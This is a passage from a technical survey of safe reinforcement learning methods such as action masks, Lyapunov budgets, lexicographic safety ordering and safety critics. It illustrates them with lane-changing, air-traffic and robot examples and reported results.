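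The main experiment was lane changing in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car had the same three actions as in the earlier examples, while a separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The reward was 1 minus the relative difference between actual and desired speed, so driving at 24 m/s instead of 30 earned 0.8. Three rules defined the safe action set:

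- A lane change had to pass a check by a planner that predicted the traffic, and it had to keep the car on the road.
- The car had to move right if it had a clear gap of at least ten seconds both in its own lane and in the lane to its right. It could not move left if its own lane and the left lane were both that clear.
- The car could change lanes at most twice in five steps, or ten seconds.

All the methods learned from the same 500,000 transitions of exploratory driving, with 2.5 million updates. One baseline applied the rules only when acting. In a second, lane changes and driving further to the left reduced the reward. A third added a loss term, λQ², for each recorded action that broke a rule. This term pushes the value of a forbidden action towards zero, which lowers it in this task, where values are mostly positive, but would raise it in a task with negative values.

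Kalweit's group tried 50 random settings for each of the two penalty baselines, training with half the usual number of updates. For each baseline, they kept the setting with the fewest violations among those where the car still changed lanes. Most settings produced either a fast car with many violations or a slow one with few.

The final comparison averaged ten training runs per method, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles. The constrained DQN was the only agent that met every rule at every step. It also drove fast and varied least between runs, while the two penalty baselines varied widely. The car with the late mask stayed in its starting lane in all ten runs.

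The penalty baselines had a harder task than the constrained DQN. Both used the crash-avoidance mask when acting, so neither broke that rule, but they had to learn to keep right and to limit their lane changes. The reward penalty also didn't match the keep-right rule, because it penalised driving on the left even when the right lane wasn't clear. The constrained DQN had all three rules in its mask, which largely explains why it never broke the crash-avoidance or keep-right rules.

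The late mask is the better comparison because it used the same rules and differed only in learning. Its complete failure is surprising because the two-path example predicts poor choices rather than no lane changes. The comfort rule might explain this. If the predicted number of lane changes came from an unrestricted policy that changes lanes often, the mask would reject almost every lane change, including ones that a restricted car could make safely.

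Kalweit and colleagues also trained the method on 147 hours of recordings from German motorways. They took five-step sequences around lane changes, which gave about 20,000 transitions. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent drove as well as one trained in simulation, but the difference grew with 50 or more vehicles. They used the recordings only for training and did not run the policy in a real car.

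### Limits on a learned safety value

Designers who can't write the rules down can use a learned Q_c instead and allow an action only if, for example, Q_c(s, a) is at most 0.05. The actions this limit permits depend on Q_c's time horizon.

If Q_c measures the risk of the current step alone, the agent may accept a 5% chance of failure at every step. Over 20 steps, its chance of failing at least once can reach

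1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Keeping the total to 5% would require a limit of about 0.0026 per step.

A Q_c that covers the whole future has the same fault if it is computed for the safest later policy. Suppose that at each of 20 steps an agent can act boldly, with a 5% chance of crashing, or cautiously, with none. Q_c for the bold action is then 0.05 at every step, because it counts only cautious actions afterwards. A filter that allows a 5% risk never removes the bold action, and an agent that always chooses it has a 64% chance of crashing within the 20 steps.

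If Q_c instead measures risk under the policy the agent will actually follow, the bold action passes at the last step. It fails one step earlier, because the total risk, including that of the bold action at the last step, is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.098. The trip then stays within the limit, but the agent leaves all the permitted risk for the last step, even if the bold action would earn more at the start. The car in the two-step example lost most of its reward in the same way.

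Learned values also contain errors, and the most harmful are underestimates of risk, which let unsafe actions through the mask. In the middle lane, moving left has a crash probability of 0.08 and the highest task value. If errors in its estimated crash probability are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the estimate falls below a limit of 0.05 about 16% of the time, and the car then moves left. Lowering the limit to 0.02 reduces this to about 2%. But with errors of the same size, the lower limit would also block keeping the lane, which has a true risk of 0.01, 37% of the time.

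The constrained update carries such errors into the task value. In the earlier example, the target for entering the middle lane is 8.2 when moving left passes and 6.4 when it fails. A small change in Q_c near the limit can therefore cause a large change in Q_r.

### Spreading one budget over many states

Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), turn a budget for the whole episode into a test for each state. Their method gives every state an allowance L(s) for the cost still to come. L is a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to track the energy a system loses over time. The allowance at the start must not exceed the budget d, and it is zero at the end. In every other state, the policy must satisfy

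E[ c(s, a) + L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The expected cost of the current step, plus the allowance for the next state, must not exceed the current allowance. Applying this condition at each step in turn shows that the expected cost of the whole episode is at most L(s₀), and therefore at most d.

The method builds the allowances from a policy that already meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and a cautious policy has an expected cost of 0.0005 at each of 20 steps, or 0.01 in total. The simplest version divides the unused 0.04 equally among the steps, adding 0.002 to each. With k steps left, the allowance is 0.0025k, so the agent may incur an expected cost of up to 0.0025 at each step.

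A greedy agent can't take an action with an expected cost of 0.05 under this limit, but an agent that samples its actions can take it occasionally. If the agent takes it 4% of the time and acts cautiously otherwise, its expected cost is about 0.0025.

The algorithm improves the policy within these limits, calculates new allowances from the improved policy, and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in this sequence meets the budget if the first one does, and that task performance never gets worse.

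In the two-step lane example, the method starts with a policy that keeps the lane at both steps, and divides the allowance of one lane change equally between them. The car may then change lanes with probability 0.5 at each step, which earns 2 on average. This uses the whole allowance, so further iterations don't alter the policy. Unlike the first iteration of the earlier method, this policy meets the limit on average, but a quarter of its trips include two lane changes. It earns less than the 3 available from changing lanes at the first step and keeping the lane at the second.

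Chow and colleagues also consider unequal allowances, chosen to maximize their sum. This puts the entire unused budget on the state that the current policy visits least. If that state averaged 0.1 visits per episode and the unused budget were 0.04, its extra allowance would be 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so the extra allowance may go to a state where taking risks doesn't increase reward.

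The best policy is sure to fit within the allowances only if the starting policy is close enough to it, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy. Chow and colleagues report that the method often finds a nearly optimal policy in practice. They also built a DQN version, but it learns the costs and allowances, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### A relative threshold for air traffic

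A threshold can also change with the current estimates. In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to fly one aircraft to a target through traffic on fixed routes. The agent chose among nine combinations of speed and direction. One network learned from a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a tiny penalty for each step. The other learned from penalties of 1 for a collision and 0.5 for flying too close to another aircraft. Their method, SafeDQN, differs from the two methods of that name described earlier.

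The agent rejects actions whose safety value is below the average for the current state. It then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of the two values. At least one action always remains, since the highest safety value can't be below the average.

This rule ranks the actions but doesn't limit the risk. In the middle lane, the three crash probabilities of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.02 average about 0.037, so the rule allows keeping the lane and moving right. If every probability were ten times higher, it would still allow both, with risks of 0.10 and 0.20. In a state where every action is almost perfectly safe, it would still reject any that were slightly riskier than average.

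Wang's group tested each agent in 500 scenarios with five routes and 500 with ten. The "local" agents in the table trained with varying numbers of routes and observed only the three nearest aircraft. The others trained with a fixed number of routes and observed all the traffic. These are the results with ten routes:

| Agent | Collisions | Average steps | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15.0% | 203 | 0.0% |
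| SafeDQN | 11.8% | 325 | 3.8% |
| Local DQN | 11.8% | 217 | 0.0% |
| Local SafeDQN | 2.0% | 316 | 1.8% |

Among the local agents, SafeDQN cut collisions from 59 to 10 in 500 flights but needed about 46% more steps. It also reached the target more often, in about 96% of flights compared with 88%, because fewer flights ended in a collision. Its advantage in keeping aircraft apart shrank when the number of routes rose above 20.

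The mask changed how the agent acted but not its learning target. Wang and colleagues didn't test two networks without the threshold, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the mask and how much from learning safety separately.

### Automaton-constrained Q-learning

Manganaris and colleagues apply a threshold to a learned safety value, both when choosing actions and in the learning targets. The safety value, Q_m, is the worst future margin. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_r among those with Q_m above zero, and the targets for both Q_r and Q_m assume that it will follow the same rule in the next state.

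The rules can also change during a task. A robot might have to avoid a region until it reaches its first goal, but may then cross it on the way to its second. An automaton, which is a list of stages with conditions for moving between them, tracks which rules apply. The current stage is part of the state, so the agent can learn a different set of safe actions for each stage.

The experiments used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, each with a short list of movement directions. Each agent had 5 million interactions and five training runs. On the three tasks with safety rules, the method completed the task without breaking a rule in 60% to 100% of test episodes. Two earlier methods for tasks with temporal-logic rules never exceeded 15%. When a rule was broken, one subtracted 1,000 from the reward and the other ended the episode.

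These averages hide large differences between training runs. For the point mass with a temporary forbidden region, the success rate was 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is what three perfect runs and two complete failures would give.

Manganaris and colleagues tested the safety value itself by replacing the worst margin with a discounted sum of costs, using the best of four limits. Success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. This is strong evidence for the margin in these tasks, though four limits are a narrow search because the sum's scale depends on the discount and the episode length.

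The comparison with the earlier methods is harder to interpret. The new method also relabels failed attempts as successful attempts at whatever goal the robot reached. Without this relabelling, its success rate across most tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, so much of its lead probably has little to do with safety. Manganaris and colleagues left out standard safe reinforcement learning methods because these assume fixed rules, so the study doesn't show whether a learned mask works better than a multiplier.

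The convergence proof requires a finite number of states, a permitted action in every state and a safety discount that approaches 1, but the experiments capped the discount at 0.98. A tenth of the training actions were chosen at random, without using the safety value, so the mask did not keep the robot safe while it learned.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A mask removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, but a safety filter can also correct an unsafe choice afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares masking with two such corrections. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either picked at random from the safe actions or supplied by a backup controller. Projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. This is the usual method for continuous actions, but discrete actions may have no useful measure of distance.

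When the filter replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether to record the selected action or the executed one. Suppose the agent selects "move left", but the filter makes the car keep its lane. Recording "keep lane" accurately describes what the car did. If "move left" is recorded with the same outcome, the agent learns what happens when it selects that action under this filter.

The second option can solve the two-path problem with an ordinary Q-learning target. When the agent selects the unsafe branch, the filter sends it down the safe one, so the agent learns a value of 1 for both. The upper path then has a value of 1, so the agent takes the lower path. But the learned values depend on the filter. If an engineer removes it, the agent may take the unsafe branch, because both branches have the same value. A small penalty for each correction would give the unsafe branch a lower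 value.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms, including DQN, with ten training runs each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered agents still committed some after their learning levelled off. The methods prevented violations by design, because each filter used a model of the system and verified every action against bounded disturbances.

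On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on average. But three of the five algorithms used continuous actions, which required a new, simple form of masking that fits few problems well. Krasowski and colleagues say that masking is easy to implement and performs well for discrete actions. The average is therefore weak evidence against masking in a DQN.

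Adding a penalty for each correction gave the best results for both replacement and projection, with a higher average reward than the unfiltered agents. Recording the corrected action made replacement worse, especially with PPO, which assumes its training data comes from its current policy. Q-learning doesn't make this assumption, so the result may not apply to a DQN.

### When no action passes

A mask needs a rule for states in which every action fails the test. Without one, the agent has no action to choose, and the maximum in the constrained update is undefined. The best solution is to avoid such states. Krasowski and colleagues accept an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one acceptable action. An agent that starts in a state with an acceptable action therefore has one at every step until the episode ends.

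Checking this requires a model that covers everything the environment might do. In traffic, another driver can cause a crash whatever the car does, so designers often weaken the requirement to count only violations the car is responsible for.

Kalweit and colleagues avoid an empty set of safe actions by treating "keep lane" as safe in every state and giving safety priority when rules conflict. The agent therefore always has an action available, but that action may still lead to a crash. For example, if the truck ahead brakes hard while vehicles fill both neighbouring lanes, the mask permits keeping the lane even if a collision will follow. In their experiments, a separate distance controller had to deal with that danger, so the clean safety record depends partly on how well that controller worked.

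Another option is to take the action with the best safety value, as Manganaris and colleagues do. The learning target should then use the task value of that action, because the agent will take it. This can lead the agent towards dangerous states if the mask checks only one step ahead. Suppose every action in a state has a crash risk above 0.05, but the safest has a task value of 9. A one-step mask may allow the agent to enter that state, and the learning target for the earlier action would include that 9. A safety value that covers the whole future can prevent this by counting the later risk when the mask tests the earlier action.

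A backup controller is more reliable if it has a tested way to bring the system to a safe stop. The designer should record how often the agent uses any fallback, since a policy that regularly depends on one is operating outside the limit the mask was supposed to enforce.

An agent that always takes the safest action may also choose based on a tiny difference in estimated risk. If one action has an estimated crash risk of 0.060 and a task value of 3, and another has a risk of 0.061 and a value of 8, the agent takes the first. It gives up 5 units of reward for a difference in risk that is probably smaller than the error in either estimate.

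## Ranking safety above the task

A risk budget helps only if the designer knows roughly how safe the agent can be. Suppose the safest possible driving has a crash probability of 0.002 in light traffic and 0.06 in heavy traffic. A budget of 0.05 allows the car to take 25 times the necessary risk in light traffic. In heavy traffic, no policy meets the budget, so a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising and an action mask may leave no action to choose.

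A designer can ask for the safest attainable policy and, if several are equally safe, the one with the most task reward. This is called a lexicographic order, after dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends it when nobody knows in advance what level of safety the environment allows.

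### Choosing an action

With a safety value Q_c, where lower is safer, and a tolerance τ, the agent chooses in three steps:

1. Find the lowest Q_c among the available actions.
2. Keep every action whose Q_c is at most τ above it.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest Q_r.

In the middle lane, the crash probabilities are 0.01 for keeping the lane, 0.08 for moving left and 0.02 for moving right. Under a strict order, with τ = 0, the car keeps its lane. With a tolerance of 0.02, the car may also move right, but it still keeps its lane because that has a task value of 6, compared with 3 for moving right. Once the tolerance reaches 0.07, the car may also move left, and it does so because that has the highest task value, 8.

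Under a strict order, the robot takes the slow route, the only one of the three with no crash risk. A tolerance of 0.05 also allows the middle route, and the robot takes it because 6 is more than 4. But the middle route's risk is exactly at the limit, so an estimate of 0.051 would send the robot back to the slow route. A tolerance of 0.06 would make the choice more stable and still exclude the fast route.

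*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives the strict order from an axiom called Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without it. A single reward signal cannot express this preference in general, but it may be enough for a particular problem. For example, any crash penalty above 60 also makes the robot take the slow route.

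They also prove that under a strict order, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. A budget may instead require the agent to randomise. Their theorem assumes a finite problem and a discount factor below 1 for every objective, so it doesn't directly cover an undiscounted crash probability. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that the strict order suits only objectives that people would never trade against each other, which may be uncommon.

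### The learning targets

The agent also needs targets that match this way of choosing. In lexicographic Q-learning, they are

target for Q_c: c + γ min Q_c(s′, a′), over all next actions

target for Q_r: r + γ max Q_r(s′, a′), over next actions within τ of the safest

The task target has the same form as the constrained update, but the safe action set depends on the best safety value in each state, so it always contains at least one action. For the car entering the middle lane, a tolerance of 0.02 gives the earlier target of 6.4, and a tolerance of 0.07 gives 8.2.

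Because the safety target assumes the safest later policy, Q_c can underestimate the risk when τ is above zero.

### From 1998 to a convergence proof

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) introduced ranked objectives to reinforcement learning in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They thought this was most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and another criterion can decide between them. Accounts of their algorithm differ. Skalse's group treats it as lexicographic Q-learning with a tolerance of zero, while Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that cuts off each value at a fixed threshold.

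Skalse and colleagues added the tolerance and a proof that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy. The proof has five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state without limit.
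- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions, in every state and for every objective.

The first four conditions closely resemble those for ordinary Q-learning, including the requirement that the agent try dangerous actions. Skalse's group claims safety only for the final policy.

The designer can't check the last condition in advance because it depends on the true values, which the agent is trying to learn. In the middle lane, the smallest gap in crash probability is 0.01, but another state might have a gap of 0.0001, and the tolerance would have to be smaller still.

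Taken literally, the condition also rules out ties, because two equally safe actions have a gap of zero and no positive tolerance is below that. Under a strict order, the task value matters only when actions tie on safety, so the theorem as stated covers only problems in which the task value never matters. The proof still works if the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero gap, because as the estimates improve, tied actions end up within τ of each other and unequal ones end up more than τ apart.

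The tolerance τ has to be positive because estimates of equal values are rarely identical. If two actions both have a true risk of 0.01 but the estimates are 0.0099 and 0.0101, an agent with τ = 0 drops the second action, even if it is much better for the task. Skalse and colleagues suggest letting τ fall very slowly to zero. They expect this to work in practice, but if τ shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent may permanently discard actions that are equally safe.

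They also suggest a proportional tolerance, such as 10% of the best value, for problems where the reward scale is unknown. This works poorly for small risks. If the safest action has no risk, the tolerance is 10% of zero, which is zero, and the robot goes back to the slow route.

### How much safety a tolerance can give up

For tolerances that break the fifth condition, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. Once learning has settled, the policy's expected discounted cost is at most τ/(1 − γ) above the lowest attainable. The agent can give up as much as τ at each step, and the discounted total is

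τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ)

| Tolerance τ | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

A bound of 5 is uninformative if Q_c is a probability, since the loss cannot exceed 1, but it is informative if the cost can be 1 at every step, since the discounted total can then reach 100. The bound is also tight. An agent that stays in one state forever and can choose between a cost of 0.05 and a cost of 0 at each step may choose 0.05 every time, for a discounted total of exactly 5.

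Crash risks can build up in the same way. In the earlier 20-step example, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the bold action, with its 5% crash risk, at every step, so the agent may again crash on 64% of its trips. Computing Q_c for the policy that the agent actually follows helped with a fixed limit, but it doesn't help here. If the risk over the later steps is R, the cautious action has a total risk of R and the bold one has 0.05 + 0.95R. Most of the later risk cancels because both actions share it, leaving a gap of 0.05(1 − R), which never exceeds the tolerance.

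To limit the extra risk to 0.05 at γ = 0.99, the designer needs a tolerance of 0.0005. A neural network's errors may be much larger than that, in which case which actions pass would depend on random errors. A tolerance large enough to cover those errors may be too large for the bound to offer any protection.

The same bound applies to the task, so the final reward is at most τ/(1 − γ) below that of the strictly optimal policy. With three or more ranked objectives, the bound covers only the first two. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy stops changing. Skalse's group notes that an agent might keep switching if an action lies exactly at the edge of the tolerance, as the middle route does.

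### Safety that is good enough

Thresholded ordering ignores differences in safety beyond a set level. The agent compares actions by the larger of Q_c and a threshold d, so all actions with an expected cost of d or less count as equally safe, and the agent chooses the one with the highest task value. If no action meets the threshold, the agent takes the safest one.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference from a tolerance with a journey. A tolerance allows the traveller to be, say, 20% slower than the fastest possible time, while a threshold asks for arrival within 30 minutes. The two can lead to different choices if ice adds the same crash risk to all three of the robot's routes:

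| Added risk | Strict order | Tolerance 0.05 | Threshold 0.05 | Mask with limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| 0.03 | Slow | Middle | Slow | Slow |
| 0.06 | Slow | Middle | Slow | None |

With 0.06 of added risk, the tolerance still selects the middle route, which now has a crash probability of 0.11. The threshold selects the slow route, and the mask leaves no route to select unless it has a fallback rule.

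### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Q-learning target is based on the Bellman equation, which assumes that the best next action depends only on the current state. With a threshold on total cost, the best action can also depend on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

Suppose a driver wants the most enjoyable journey but may spend at most 5 on tolls per trip. The main road to a halfway town costs 1 but is closed on half of all days, and the detour costs 4. From the town, a plain road costs 1 and has an enjoyment value of 4, while a scenic road costs 3 and has a value of 10.

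| Way into town | Total toll, plain road | Total toll, scenic road | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2 | 4 | Scenic |
| Detour | 5 | 7 | Plain |

The best road out of town depends on how the driver got there, which a Q-value for the town doesn't take into account. Thresholded Q-learning compares only the tolls still to come, 1 on the plain road and 3 on the scenic road, with the threshold of 5. Both are below it, so the driver always takes the scenic road and exceeds the budget on half of all trips. With a threshold of 2, the driver would always take the plain road, even on the half of trips where the scenic road is better and within budget.

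Tercan and Prabhu's result is consistent with the theorem by Shakerinava's group, even though both papers call their problem a lexicographic MDP. The theorem covers a strict order, where the agent always prefers a lower future cost, regardless of the cost it has already incurred.

A second failure occurs in a small maze where reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding penalty tiles ranks second. The direct path takes two steps and crosses a penalty tile, while the detour takes four. The first objective gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

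With discounting and a threshold of 1, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent chooses actions based only on the goal and walks straight over the penalty tile. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it never has a reason to go there.

A tolerance doesn't solve the problem either. At γ = 0.9, the direct path is worth 0.9 at the start and the detour 0.729, so the agent needs a tolerance of at least 0.171 to take the detour. In the last square before the goal, entering the goal is worth 1, and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9. The tolerance must be below 0.1 to rule out bumping into the wall. Otherwise, the agent can stay there forever. Tercan and Prabhu show that one tolerance can meet both requirements only if γ is below about 0.62.

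### Proposed repairs

For the toll problem, Tercan and Prabhu add the remaining budget to the state. "In town with 4 left" and "in town with 1 left" are then different states, so ordinary Q-learning can learn a different choice for each. At the end of the trip, the driver receives the enjoyment value if the trip stayed within budget, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the overspend. They prove that this single reward ranks trips the same way as the original two objectives.

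The larger state space slows learning. Early in training, before the agent has learned to stay within the budget, every completed trip brings a penalty, so the agent may learn to avoid finishing. The method also needs a cost that the agent can count as it goes, like the lane changes in the earlier two-step example.

A second proposal changes the target for the first objective to use the action that the agent would actually take next. This removes the false prediction that the agent will reach the goal later, but it can make the values cycle. Once an action passes the threshold test, the agent starts choosing it, its value falls, and it fails the test again. A buffer around the threshold can stop the policy from switching, but the result then depends on the starting estimates.

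Their main proposal adjusts the policy directly instead of using Q-learning. At each update, the algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and computes the policy change that would improve it fastest. It then alters that change to avoid harming any higher-ranked objective. In a maze where avoiding penalties ranked first, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with a 90% success rate over 100 episodes, compared with only 4 of 10 in a maze where reaching the goal ranked first. The method handles problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but these results are too uneven to call it reliable.

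### Ranked objectives in urban driving

Li and Czarnecki applied ranked objectives to a DQN that drove through a simulated junction between a major and a minor road. The car could choose one of seven levels of braking or acceleration, or one of two lane changes. Its four objectives, in order, were to avoid impossible lane changes, stay safe, obey traffic rules, and drive quickly and comfortably. The agent learned the objectives for safety and traffic rules, while hand-written rules covered the other two.

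The safety signal was −1 for a collision, or when a collision was less than three seconds away and the gap was still closing. An action passed if its safety value was within 0.2 of the best. Li and Czarnecki used this tolerance during training and then adjusted it by hand on the training scenarios.

They chose a tolerance because the thresholded version, which they attribute to Gábor's group, clips values inside the learning target and so introduces a bias. With a threshold of 0.1 on expected cost and γ = 0.99, every sufficiently safe action should have a stored value of exactly 0.1. If the network overestimates the next state's value by more than about 0.001, the target rises above 0.1 and a safe action appears to exceed the threshold. Clipping removes underestimates, so they can't offset these overestimates.

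They trained three agents. The first was a DQN whose reward was a weighted sum of the objectives. The second used the ranking. The third also used the ranking, but it learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles and judged each action by the worst of these values. The table gives violation rates over 1,000 test episodes.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
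|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DQN | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked DQN | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked DQN with a value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Ranking safety above the task reduced collisions by two-thirds, and using separate values for each vehicle reduced the remaining collisions by another two-thirds. The third agent reached a good policy in 500,000 steps, compared with 3 million for the second. Each step took nearly twice as long to compute, so the third agent's training time was about a third of the second's. On a ring road that was not used in training, the third agent crashed in 3.5% of episodes.

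The comparison probably overstates the benefit of ranking. The ranked agents had hand-written rules for two objectives and a hand-tuned tolerance, while the weighted DQN had to learn from one combined reward. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much improvement, but they acknowledge that a good set might exist. At one stage the weighted agent had fewer collisions because it had learned to stop in the middle of the road until the traffic cleared. Putting safety first also did not make the driving safe, since even the best agent crashed 36 times in 1,000 episodes.

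Recent work has looked for better ways to decide when two actions are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026), a driving paper that shares its main title with the work on axioms, compares pairs of actions by their whole distributions of returns. An action remains a candidate for an objective unless another dominates it, and the remaining candidates determine both the agent's choice and the training targets. This could distinguish a small, certain cost from a rare disaster with the same average, which a tolerance on Q_c can't do. Other work extends the ranking beyond Q-learning. *LPPG-RL* (2025) develops projected policy updates for ranked objectives, and *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a safety-first hierarchy to offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data.

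## Limiting violations while the agent learns

Ranking safety above the task can make the final policy safe, but the agent may still crash many times while it learns. Suppose the robot prefers the slow route, which never crashes, from its first trip. It explores with an ε that falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 trips, so it picks a route at random on about 550 of them. A random route has an average crash probability of 0.05, which gives about 27 crashes. If ε then stays at 0.1, the robot crashes about five times in every further 1,000 trips.

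These crashes happen because random exploration ignores Q_c. The designer can apply the mask to random actions too, but this works only if Q_c is accurate. Training Q_c accurately usually requires data from failures. After 100 trips on the fast route, for example, about ten have ended in a crash, and the robot's estimate of the crash probability has a standard error of 0.03.

Changing the starting value of Q_c doesn't avoid this. If every estimate starts at 0, all three routes pass the mask until the robot has crashed on the dangerous ones. Starting every estimate at 1 blocks all three routes, so the robot never collects the data that would correct the estimates.

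The information can come from a practice environment, labelled failures, recorded behaviour, a trusted controller or a model of the system, but it must not come from crashes on the real task.

### A practice environment

An agent can first train where crashing does little harm, then use what it learned to filter its actions on the real task. Srinivasan and colleagues train a task policy and a safety critic together on an easier task, usually for 500,000 steps. During this training, the agent favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the limit, because these give the most information about where the boundary lies. The agent then learns a harder task, with the critic filtering every action it tries.

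The actions are continuous, so the algorithm draws a batch of candidates from the policy, discards those with a Q_c above the limit and picks from the rest. If all of them exceed it, the algorithm takes the one with the lowest Q_c. An agent with three actions could check all three.

In simulation, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning the faster gait, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent with the critic fell in 1% of episodes. A simulated hand that learned to rotate a cube dropped it less often than any of the alternatives, but it was overcautious and performed worse on the task than the unfiltered agent.

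Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted chance of failure stays within the limit throughout the second phase, given four assumptions:

- Q_c is exact.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the agent meets later.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit.

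The last assumption excludes small risks that build up, such as the bold action in the 20-step example, which has a 5% crash risk under a limit of 5%. The experiments don't rely on these assumptions, and the proof limits only a discounted probability. The default settings were a limit of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7, so an action certain to cause a fall seven steps later has a Q_c of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and passes the test. One step later, the value is about 0.12 and every action fails the test, but by then the fall may be unavoidable.

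The implementation also computes Q_c differently from the theory. The safety target uses next actions from the unfiltered policy, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. Q_c therefore evaluates a less cautious policy than the one the agent follows, which may partly explain the overcaution with the cube.

If the practice environment is too different from the real one, the agent will fail after taking actions that Q_c rated as safe. If the agent often has to use the fallback, the critic has the opposite problem and rates unfamiliar but harmless states as dangerous.

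Sue and colleagues also learn their safety value in simulation, but their filter is separate from the task policy and substitutes the safest action only when the chosen one doesn't score above a threshold. They prove that if the threshold is 0 and the safety value is exact, an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe. This follows because a state is safe only if its safest action keeps the agent within the safe states.

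They tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a forbidden circle to reach a goal. These are averages over ten training runs, each tested for 100 episodes:

| Method | Mean return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Reward penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
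| Safety filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the most reward among the methods with no violations, but only about 15% of what the unrestricted agent earned. A parameter search set its threshold at 67, rather than the theoretical value of 0. The same filter also kept a uniformly random policy safe in every test episode, so an agent using such a filter could explore freely, at least in the environment where the filter was trained.

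A filter trained in an inaccurate simulator may need a higher threshold on the real system, as a test on a soft robotic limb showed. The limb bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it, and the filter used a DQN with four actions, one for each diagonal direction. Sue and colleagues' best simulator had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half of the limb's 30-degree limit. The filter kept the real limb within this limit only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative. Raising the threshold until violations stop requires some tests on the real system, and those tests can cause violations.

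### Labelled failures and dead-ends

An agent without a practice environment can still limit how often it repeats a dangerous action. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study dead-ends, states from which a bad ending is unavoidable, much like the irrecoverable states in the work on safety filters. They assume that the environment signals a bad ending when it happens, but not that it signals a dead-end, which the agent may enter long before.

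Dead-ends make random exploration slow as well as dangerous. Suppose an agent must cross a bridge in 20 steps, and half of the actions at each step lead off the side. A random agent reaches the far end about once in a million attempts. Fatemi and colleagues call this combination of many dead-ends and a distant reward the bridge effect.

Under a rule called security, if an action leads to a dead-end or a bad ending with probability p, the agent may choose it with a probability of at most 1 − p. The agent therefore never tries an action that is certain to lead to a dead-end. If the chance is 90%, it tries the action at most 10% of the time.

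The agent doesn't know p, but it can learn a value that is at least as large. Let Q_c be the undiscounted probability of a bad ending after an action if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A dead-end always leads to a bad ending, so it contributes its full probability to Q_c, and other next states can only add to the total. Therefore Q_c ≥ p, and the rule holds if

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − Q_c(s, a)

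The agent can meet this limit by exploring with a random walk that chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 − Q_c. If three actions have Q_c values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent picks them 67%, 33% and 0% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues compared this random walk with standard exploration methods in two sets of experiments, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past a long series of hazards to reach the first reward.

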